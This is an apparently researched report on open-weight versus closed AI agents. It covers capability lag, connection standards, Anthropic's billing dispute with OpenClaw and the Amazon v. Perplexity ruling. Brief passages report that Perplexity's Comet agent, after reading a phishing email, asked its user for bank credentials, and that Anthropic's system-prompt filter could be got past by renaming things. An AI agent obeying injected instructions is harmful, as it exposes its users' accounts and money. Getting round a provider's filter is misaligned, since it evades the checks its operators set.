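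In cybersecurity the gap is wider. The research group Epoch AI combines several security tests into one score, and by that measure open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 160. That is between the scores of GPT-5.4, released in March (157), and GPT-5.5, released in April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a lag stated to the nearest month may be too precise.

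The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated that open models trail the frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months, the figure that featured in the debate over release rules. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models have therefore been catching up in cyber capability, though they remain further behind there than in general ability.

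Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results from 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests whose questions are public and by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, or similar ones, without making the model better at anything else. If so, the shorter estimates understate the lag.

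The gap also varies by task. Mozilla lists Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, as leading in website design and almost level with OpenAI's Sol on command-line work (88.3 to 88.8), although the developers themselves ran most of these tests. In professional office work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Closed models also did much better at finding several facts in a very long text. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%, a weakness that could hamper an agent that has to remember weeks of email.

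Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and writing short reports, with a workspace and roughly the briefing a new colleague would get. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis, but Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with those. The experiment was small, with only one attempt at each task, but it suggests that a three-month lag on an index can understate how far open models trail closed ones in practical work.

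### From months behind to hours of work

The time horizon, a measure used by the evaluation group METR, makes it possible to express a lag in months as a difference in the length of task agents can handle. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They run each agent on the same tasks six times and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

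The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish faster than people. An agent also doesn't succeed half the time on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

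Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November and estimated that horizons double every 3.6 months. Suppose an open model is exactly where the closed frontier was some months ago. Its horizon is then

27 hours × 2^(−lag ÷ 3.6)

where the lag is in months. A lag of three months is 0.83 of a doubling, so the closed horizon is 1.78 times as long as the open one, and 27 divided by 1.78 is about 15.

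| Lag | Doublings behind | Implied open horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.83 | about 15 hours |
| 4.4 months | 1.22 | about 12 hours |
| 6 months | 1.67 | about 8.5 hours |
| 6.5 months | 1.81 | about 8 hours |

On these assumptions, an agent running Kimi could handle work that would take a skilled person about two working days, and an agent running the best closed model could handle work that would take more than three. For a job that takes a person an hour, such as comparing insurance quotes, the difference would hardly matter.

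But a benchmark lag may not equal a time-horizon lag. An index averages many kinds of question, most of them short, and two models with the same average can differ greatly in how well they recover from a mistake made 50 steps earlier. Performance on long tasks also depends on the harness, which is largely left out of an index of models. The cybersecurity lag is a particularly poor estimate of the time-horizon lag, because METR's tasks cover software and machine learning as well as security. The formula also assumes steady doubling, but METR changed its tasks over time. Its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and the 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

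The 4.4 months in the table come from a more direct comparison, in which Mozilla fitted separate trends to METR's results for open and closed models and measured the gap between them. Open models' horizons doubled every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But few of METR's results concern open models, and the latest open model in its list of updates up to May 2026 is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. The newer estimate of the frontier's doubling time, 3.6 months, is also shorter than that of either trend. If that estimate is right, open models would not be catching up.

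### What could move the mix

Many users choose open weights mainly for their price. Any company with enough chips can usually offer an open-weight model, so hosts compete on price, which puts pressure on closed models too. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. It also calculates that in early September the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's main index.

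Open models are not guaranteed to stay cheaper than closed ones. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first rise in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Willison notes is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Users who run agents all day will quickly notice such differences. Closed companies can also offer a flat monthly price for their own agents, as Anthropic did while charging separately for use through outside agents.

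Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, helps the followers keep up. A developer sends a strong model many thousands of problems, records its answers or the steps it takes with tools, and trains a cheaper model to reproduce them. This saves the developer much of the cost of working out how to solve the problems. Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether Chinese and open-model companies could compete with the frontier this way. They can do so only while they have access to the stronger model's outputs. Its owner can close suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning, but can't easily tell distillers from other heavy users.

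Closed companies have a source of training data that is harder to copy. They see how millions of people use their products and which results those people accept or reject. The Interconnects newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs may pull ahead by training directly on this feedback. An open developer such as Moonshot learns little from a copy of its Kimi model running on someone else's server.

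A company can also keep its strongest model from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders of important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the roughly five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone. Withholding a model has mixed effects on the balance between open and closed agents. It denies followers the outputs they would need for distillation, but ordinary customers of closed products can't use the model either, so the gap they notice shrinks even if the gap between laboratories grows.

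The largest change would come if companies stopped releasing model weights. Training a leading model is expensive, and publishing its weights lets other hosts undersell the developer. Moonshot sold access to Kimi exclusively for 12 days before releasing the weights. It could wait 12 months with its next model, or never release the weights. Existing copies would still work but would become outdated. If nobody published a stronger open model for a year, the lag that Raschka measures would rise from 93 days to 458.

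So far, companies have continued to release open weights. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it. But companies publish for different reasons, such as winning customers for their cloud services or weakening a rival, and any of those reasons could disappear. According to Interconnects, the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

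### Three possible outcomes

Closed products could come to dominate, probably because free releases end or because the gap on long tasks widens. Flat subscription prices would speed this up. OpenClaw could survive as a harness for closed models, but its users would depend on companies that sell competing agents. A lag of more than a year on Raschka's measure would be the sign of this shift. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a year's lag would mean that closed agents could handle tasks about ten times as long. Open agents would still be legal, but safety rules written for a few large providers would cover nearly everyone, and lawmakers would have little reason to adapt them for the rest.

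On present evidence, the most likely outcome is a lasting split by task, with open models doing cheap, repetitive work such as sorting invoices and closed models taking on new and difficult jobs. Interconnects predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation. Another Interconnects article describes how costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. The boundary between the two would move but not disappear. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey already use both kinds, and open models' general lag behind closed ones has stayed at around three or four months in Epoch's and Raschka's estimates since late 2025. If the share of developers who use both remains near half in later surveys, even as open models improve, the split is lasting. The same company would then often run open and closed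 agents on the same network, which would make separate safety rules for each awkward to apply.

Open systems could also become the default, much as Linux did on servers. Open models would need to be good enough for most long tasks and as easy to run and maintain as a rented service. The 12-point gap in production use suggests that ease of use matters at least as much as capability. A clear sign of the change would be a future edition of the AI Agent Index in which most products no longer ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Many of those products might still hide their harness from customers, as Manus did with its Qwen models. Open weights could therefore become the default while most people still used closed agents, sold by many more companies.

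## Whether common connection standards let open agents compete

Open and closed agents can divide work only if people can move their tools and data between them. Common standards have made this fairly easy for tools. But they don't help an open agent get a good model at a price its users can afford. In 2026, Anthropic and the people who ran its Claude models in OpenClaw spent months disputing that price.

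### Calling a tool through MCP

Without a common standard, developers must write a separate adapter for each pair of agent and tool. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, call this the N × M integration problem. Thirty agents and 10,000 tools would need 300,000 adapters. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each agent needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of 10,030 programs.

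The client is part of the harness, and the server is a small program between the client and the tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment.

1. The client connects to the calendar's server, which may run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the internet, and requests a list of its tools. The server returns the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
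2. The harness adds these descriptions to the text it sends to the model, together with the user's request.
3. The model returns a structured request instead of an answer. It names a tool, such as "move event", and supplies the new date and time.
4. The harness checks the request against the user's permissions and can ask the user to approve it. The client then sends it to the server.
5. The server changes the calendar and returns the result. The harness passes this to the model, which either calls another tool or tells the user that the appointment has moved.

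The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a text format in which one program names a function in another program and supplies its inputs. The model never contacts the calendar directly, so a user can switch models without touching the server. The same server can also work with both Claude Code and OpenClaw. MCP doesn't establish whether the user authorised the change, or whether the person who wrote the server is honest. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, therefore consider MCP necessary but not sufficient for governing agents.

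### Handing a task to another agent through A2A

Agent2Agent covers jobs that another agent has to plan and carry out itself. Suppose a family's agent wants a quote from a removal company's agent. The company publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what its agent can do and how to contact it. The family's agent reads the card and sends a task over HTTP, the web's standard protocol. Because a quote may take hours, the company's agent reports the task's status as it works, and can pause to request a missing detail or a person's decision. It then returns the written quote as an artifact, the protocol's term for a completed piece of work.

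Neither agent has to reveal its model, instructions or tools, an arrangement that Xiong and colleagues call opaque execution. A self-hosted agent can therefore deal with a closed one without either owner disclosing how theirs works. But if the quote is wrong, the owners will have trouble establishing whose agent made the mistake.

MCP is much more widely used than A2A. By December 2025 developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot could all connect to them, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which now oversees both standards. The Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organisations supporting A2A in April 2026 (*A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*, 2026), but an organisation can be listed as a supporter while doing little with the protocol. In November Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent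 Protocol (A2A)*, found that only five of 22 AI companies used it, so an open agent without A2A is not yet at much of a disadvantage.

Even an open standard takes work to follow. Version 1.0 of A2A renamed the states of a task, so that "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", and removed the label that older programs used to recognise each kind of message. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, warns that these changes affect every program that reads the messages. A volunteer project has to wait for a contributor with free time to make the update, which a large company can assign to an engineer.

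### What a user can take along

MCP standardizes how agents connect to tools, but not how a harness connects to a new model. For that, many companies imitate the interface OpenAI designed for its own models, but not exactly. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* reports that when the Agentic AI Foundation began, Willison wished for a written specification of that interface with compliance tests, because dozens of slightly incompatible versions were in circulation. In October 2026 OpenAI contributed Open Responses, which comes close to this. It is a common format for sending requests to any provider's model and receiving its answers and tool calls.

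These standards reduce some of the costs of switching and leave others untouched.

| What the user has built up | What helps it move | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to tools | MCP | Sign in again and set permissions again |
| Written instructions and skills | Shared text formats | Adjust wording that suited the old model |
| Software that calls the model | Open Responses | Replace features that only one provider offers |
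| Memory of past conversations | A self-hosted harness, which keeps it on the user's machine | Find a way to export it from a closed agent |
| The model's saved reasoning | Very little | Let the new model work out its plan again |
| A cheap flat-rate plan | Nothing | Pay whatever the new supplier charges |

Saved reasoning is a recent addition to the list. Some models keep notes on how they reached a decision and use them in later steps of a long task. According to *Anthropic*, OpenClaw's manual page on Claude models, a conversation that moves to Claude Sonnet 5.5 keeps reasoning saved by Sonnet 5 but loses reasoning saved by Opus 5.5, and no other model can read what Sonnet 5.5 saves. So users can lose part of their work even when they switch between two models from the same company.

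Switching models can also cost money directly. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of new input, but $0.20 per million for text it has recently processed and stored. Continuing a conversation of 500,000 tokens therefore costs about 10 cents in input, while moving it to another model at the same price costs $2 for the first reply. A user who switches once will hardly notice, but a harness that tries to pick the cheapest model for every step could lose all its savings to these extra input charges.

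Users who switch models can keep their agent's memory more easily if it belongs to the harness. An analyst at the research firm Forrester had used OpenClaw as a personal assistant for weeks, and it held records of exercise, diet and family obligations. When running it on Claude became too expensive, the analyst switched it to Kimi K2.5 through OpenRouter, and the records stayed where they were. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* puts the saving at about 20-fold. Someone who leaves Muse or Dots has to replace the harness as well as the model, and neither MCP nor A2A provides a way to export the agent's memory.

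### Who governs the standards

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts many open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025, with first projects from three companies. Anthropic contributed MCP, which it had released a year earlier. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a simple text format for telling coding agents how a project works. Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, contributed the only working agent, goose, which is open source and runs on the user's own machine.

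The Agentic AI Foundation is a directed fund, meaning the Linux Foundation holds its money and projects for a stated purpose. Companies join at platinum, gold or silver level. The platinum founders were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In Linux Foundation projects, the members who pay most usually sit on a governing board that sets budgets and strategy, while technical committees and each project's maintainers decide what goes into a specification. The Agentic AI Foundation also has a board and a technical committee. David Nalley of Amazon Web Services became board chair in February 2026, with a role in setting priorities and keeping the organisation neutral, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

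A platinum member therefore can't simply buy a change to MCP. But a board that controls the budget can favour some projects over others, and a large company can gain influence by paying several engineers to work on a specification full-time, since committees tend to listen to the people who do the work.

The Agentic AI Foundation's membership grew from 49 organisations at its launch to 146 in February. It reached 190 in May, when the new members included Consumer Reports and the US Army, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). It then rose to 247 in August and 305 in October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026). The number of projects rose from three to ten.

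One of the additions was A2A, and accounts of who governs it differ because it moved. Google created the standard and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2025, where it was a separate project until summer 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported in August that A2A was joining the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

Supporters of this arrangement argue that it prevents capture, in which one company shapes a standard to its own advantage. Some evidence supports them. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all adopted a protocol designed by Anthropic, their competitor, and would have been less willing to do so if Anthropic could still change the terms alone. The members also include Huawei, the French model developer Mistral AI and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, so the foundation is not limited to American cloud companies.

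Sceptics can reply that the donors gave away only the parts they did not need to compete on. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their best models, their subscribers and control of their prices. A donor can also gain when others adopt its design. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) notes that Open Responses draws on OpenAI's own Responses API. OpenAI therefore probably has less to change than its competitors do. Membership also does not oblige a company to admit other companies' agents. Amazon's cloud division is a platinum member and one of its employees chairs the board, but Amazon keeps Muse out of its shop.

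Both arguments hold. Neutral governance makes it harder for one company to use MCP against its rivals, but it does not affect what that company charges for its model.

### The dispute over Claude in OpenClaw

Anthropic sells access to Claude in two main ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly price for use up to a limit, while developers connect their programs through an API, or programming interface, and pay for every token. OpenClaw users preferred the subscription.

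Anthropic first cut off this use on 9 January 2026. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026) reports that subscribers found two open agents, OpenCode and Clawdbot (OpenClaw's earlier name), had stopped connecting. Some people found ways around the block, and Anthropic changed its terms in February. In early April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would no longer cover outside agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) dates the change to 4 April, and The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) dates it to 5 April.

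Flat-rate plans still covered Claude Code, but subscribers had to pay for each use to run Claude in OpenClaw, either as an addition to their plan or through the API. Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance, and refunds.

Cherny gave capacity as the reason, writing that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. The Next Web reports an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time, and that one could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of API access in a day. At $1,000 a day, an agent would use API access worth the price of a $200 monthly plan in about five hours.

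Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then shutting out open source. He and the investor Dave Morin had tried to dissuade the company but gained only a week's delay. Anthropic had already blocked the tool in January, five weeks before Steinberger announced his February move to OpenAI, so the April decision was not necessarily retaliation against a competitor, though his move made it look that way. Steinberger also credited Cherny with reducing the decision's impact. Cherny had contributed changes to OpenClaw that let it reuse stored text more efficiently, which lowered the bill for people who now paid by the token.

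The rules remained confusing. Cherny said publicly that people could still run OpenClaw through Claude Code's command-line program, and Steinberger spent time adapting the software to this and switched off some features that used a lot of tokens. He then complained on the forum Hacker News, as steipete, that Anthropic still blocked parts of OpenClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. He added that anyone could get past the filter by renaming a few things, but he refused to do so.

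In May Anthropic announced that paid plans would cover outside agents again, but from a separate monthly credit. Zed, which makes a code editor, told its users that the credit would start on 15 June and would be $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. Once they had used it up, they would pay API prices. Many subscribers saw this as a cut rather than a concession, and some said they were moving to OpenAI's Codex. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that OpenAI encouraged them by giving new business customers two free months. Anthropic put the credit on hold the day it was due to start.

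Since then, use of Claude through outside apps has again counted against a subscriber's ordinary limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. But in July the Invidious Musings blogger was warned of per-token charges when signing in through the open agent Pi. The difference probably depends on how the app connects to Claude. Under Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* terms, developers may not offer a Claude login in their own apps or send requests through their users' plans. A subscriber may, however, sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, and OpenClaw can then pass its work to that copy on the same machine.

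OpenClaw users can therefore pay a flat price again if they run Anthropic's closed harness inside their open one. OpenClaw still controls which tools the agent may use, but users can no longer inspect all the code that runs the agent. They also can't count on the arrangement lasting, since Anthropic reserves the right to enforce its terms without notice, and OpenClaw's manual warns that Anthropic can change the billing at any time.

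In October Anthropic added API credits that work with any harness to some of its plans. Max subscribers can claim $100 or $200 a month, depending on their plan, and Pro subscribers get nothing, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. Unlike the credit announced in May, these credits come on top of the normal limits.

### What the change cost one user

Before April, the Forrester analyst ran OpenClaw on a Max plan, which costs $100 or $200 a month. Under the new charges, the same assistant cost $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 over a 30-day month, which is 3.75 to 15 times as much.

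| Way of running the assistant | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| Max plan before April | $100 to $200 |
| Claude with a charge for each use | $750 to $1,500 |
| Kimi K2.5 through OpenRouter | about $38 to $75 |

The analyst described this as demanding use, with coding, document review and summaries of large archives, so a typical user would have paid less. The bill was far below The Next Web's estimate of $1,000 to $5,000 a day, which must describe extreme cases. The Kimi figure is the metered bill divided by 20, and it leaves out the cost of the Max plan that the analyst kept for serious coding.

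Anthropic's prices have fallen since April, when Claude Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The current version costs $2 and $10. If the analyst's agent had used only Sonnet, the same number of tokens would now cost $500 to $1,000 a month. October's $200 credit would pay for six to 12 days of that use.

### Telling a squeeze from cost recovery

A company that supplies its own competitors can put them at a disadvantage without breaking any technical standard. It only has to charge them so much for what they need that they cannot match the price of its own product. Economists call this a margin squeeze. Let P be the price of the company's complete product, W the price that a competitor or its users pay for the essential part, and C the competitor's other costs. The competitor can match the company's price only if

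W + C ≤ P

Here the complete product is Claude Code on a Max plan, and the essential part is the model. P is $200 a month on the more expensive Max plan, and the analyst's figure for W was at least $750. OpenClaw is free, so C is roughly zero, but the total exceeds P by at least $550 a month. Steinberger could have closed that gap with a better harness only if it used far fewer tokens. Every MCP server kept working with OpenClaw as before.

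The sum doesn't prove that Anthropic did anything wrong. The API price isn't Anthropic's cost, and the company may have lost money on the flat price. As with a gym membership, subscribers who rarely use the service subsidize those who use it every day. If agents use their full allowance every day, the company has to raise the price, lower the limits or exclude some kinds of use. Anthropic's terms state that the advertised limits "assume ordinary, individual usage".

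Whether a margin squeeze is illegal also depends on the jurisdiction and on whether the company is dominant. The EU's Court of Justice held in *TeliaSonera* (2011) that a margin squeeze by a dominant company can be an abuse in itself. The US Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *linkLine* (2009). A court might not find Anthropic dominant, because OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies also sell capable models.

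The most useful evidence would be what it costs Anthropic to complete the same task with the same model in each harness. If OpenClaw cost three times as much because it repeatedly sent text that Claude Code would have stored, a surcharge would be reasonable. Cherny's improvements suggest that OpenClaw wasted some capacity. In that case, the surcharge should have shrunk as OpenClaw became more efficient, and if it stayed the same, it would look more like a squeeze on a competitor.

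It also matters whether a charge depends on how much people use or on whose software they use. In April it depended on the software. Someone who ran Claude Code all day stayed on the flat plan, while someone who sent a few messages through OpenClaw had to pay extra. A filter that recognises OpenClaw's instructions doesn't measure demand either. The plan announced in May was fairer in this respect, because the separate credit would also have covered Claude Code when it ran unattended. But people typing to Claude through Zed would still have drawn on the credit, unlike people typing the same thing into Claude Code.

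Anthropic's accounts could settle much of the question. If Claude Code would still make a profit after paying the API price for every token, outsiders could compete on the same terms. If it would lose money, Anthropic is selling its agent for less than anyone else could afford to charge for an equivalent. A regulator could demand those figures, and could also check whether Anthropic eased restrictions when it obtained more computing power or tightened them when it launched a competing feature.

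On the public evidence, Anthropic had a real cost to recover and chose to do so in a way that favoured its own products. Nothing shows that it set out to destroy OpenClaw, and Cherny's help suggests it did not, but users of an open agent faced much the same bill whatever Anthropic's motive.

Being able to change models protected OpenClaw's users. OpenClaw's manual lists subscription-style plans from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI as alternatives to Claude. OpenAI's plan is less reliable than it looks, because OpenAI sells competing agents too and faces the same costs when agents run all day. Open-weight models are a more reliable alternative because users can change hosts, as long as developers such as Moonshot keep publishing models good enough for the job.

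## Who may refuse entry to another company's agent

OpenClaw users who find Claude too expensive can switch to another model, but switching won't help if a shop refuses to admit their agent. Shops have good reasons to turn some agents away. An agent signed in to a customer's account can order the wrong goods, give away an address or obey instructions a scammer has hidden in a web page. But the company that judges an agent unsafe may also be building a competing one, or may make money from people who visit its pages themselves. Amazon does both, and since 2025 it has tried to keep other companies' agents out of its shop.

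### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can search Amazon for a product and order it from the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed on its site, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site. An agent can identify itself through its user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the program to a website. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant this way, and Amazon said it could not tell the Assistant from a human shopper.

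In a formal letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) again told Perplexity to stop. It cited press coverage of security audits by Guardio and by Brave, which makes a competing browser. Comet had reportedly read an obvious phishing email, visited the malicious website and asked its user for bank login details.

Perplexity replied publicly on 4 November, arguing that companies have no right to discriminate against users because of the AI they have chosen to represent them, and that an agent works for its user alone (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon sued the same day and was working on similar shopping tools of its own, according to Semafor's *Perplexity cries bully over Amazon's legal threats*.

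Amazon brought the suit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and that it thereby obtained information and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. Chesney called it a close question but found that Amazon would probably win. Customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but in Chesney's view it also needed Amazon's permission, which it did not have. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), an appeals court paused the order on 17 March,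 the day it was due to take effect, so Comet could keep shopping on Amazon.

### Why the appeals court held that the user enters Amazon

On 4 August a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. The panel's reasoning depends on how Comet works.

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
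2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send it back to the user's computer.
4. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The panel found that *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) explains this most clearly. EFF, a digital rights group, filed it jointly with Mozilla, the open AI research group EleutherAI and others.

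The Supreme Court had held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that accessing a computer means entering it. On that definition, Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers directly. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers actively directed what the Assistant did inside customers' accounts. But the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which the panel took to mean a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, and the panel called it a tool, however advanced. The user therefore entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

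The panel had little precedent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook, but it mostly considered whether the company had permission, not who gained access. A lower court later cleared a browser extension that passively collected data Meta had already sent to users. The Assistant does more than that extension, but it also works through the user's browser.

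*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the companies also disagreed about what the Assistant should be compared to. Perplexity likened it to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had itself described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The panel did not choose between the two comparisons.

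The panel also reasoned that if Amazon were right, customers who let the Assistant in might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. The panel doubted that Congress had intended this and applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California's law defines access more broadly, but it still applies to the person who gains or causes access.

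The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the panel thought Amazon's complaint that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price was too abstract. Customers who chose to use the Assistant would probably blame it, not Amazon, for a bad purchase. Amazon's evidence on cybersecurity was limited. The panel judged an early record and did not find that Comet is safe. Amazon can present better evidence as the case continues in the lower court.

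On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing. It argued that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

### Agents that need less direction

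A Comet user who asks the Assistant to buy a cheap kettle sets the goal, and Perplexity's servers choose where to click, so the ruling already covers an agent with some independence. But the panel observed that the Assistant cannot work entirely on its own, and Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for claims against companies whose agents have more autonomy.

Suppose a user tells an agent in January to keep the house stocked with coffee, and it places an order in June while the user is asleep. If the agent is only a tool, then either the user entered the shop by giving the standing order, or the company that runs the agent did. The more the company decides, such as when to visit and which account to use, the stronger the argument that the company entered. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers it an open question whether the distinction between tool and person will survive as agents become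 more independent.

The route matters at least as much as the autonomy. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. Applied to the agents discussed so far, the ruling gives this picture:

| Agent | Machine that contacts Amazon | How well the ruling protects the company behind it |
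|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant | The user's computer | Well, on the facts the panel considered |
| OpenClaw at home, with Claude | The user's computer | Probably well, since Anthropic only exchanges text with the harness |
| OpenClaw at home, with an open-weight model | The user's computer | No company takes part |
| OpenClaw on a rented server | The hosting company's machine | Unclear, though the user controls the software |
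| Muse | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud | Poorly, since Meta's computers contact Amazon directly |

Meta could still argue that Muse's users are the ones acting, because they press the button. In a comment on the ruling, published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a copyright case about Cablevision, which let customers record television on its machines. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Meta's argument gets weaker when an agent decides for itself when to shop.

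The ruling therefore protects self-hosted agents better than agents in a company's cloud. It does so by making the user responsible, and OpenClaw users don't have a company's legal department to defend them.

### What Amazon can still do

A ruling that an agent has not hacked a shop does not oblige the shop to serve it. In a footnote, the panel said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The panel also left open claims under other laws, and Wilson Sonsini lists several that Amazon might try. These include trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, in this case Amazon's servers), tortious interference (which here would mean persuading customers to break their agreements with Amazon), and violation of the US ban on getting around technical locks that protect copyrighted work.

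A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. But a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on hiQ's conduct.

Goldman points out that if the user is the one who enters, Amazon may pursue the user. Amazon is unlikely to sue thousands of its customers, but it can close their accounts. Goldman also worries that people could incur legal liability by accident if every website set its own conditions for software and the courts enforced them all.

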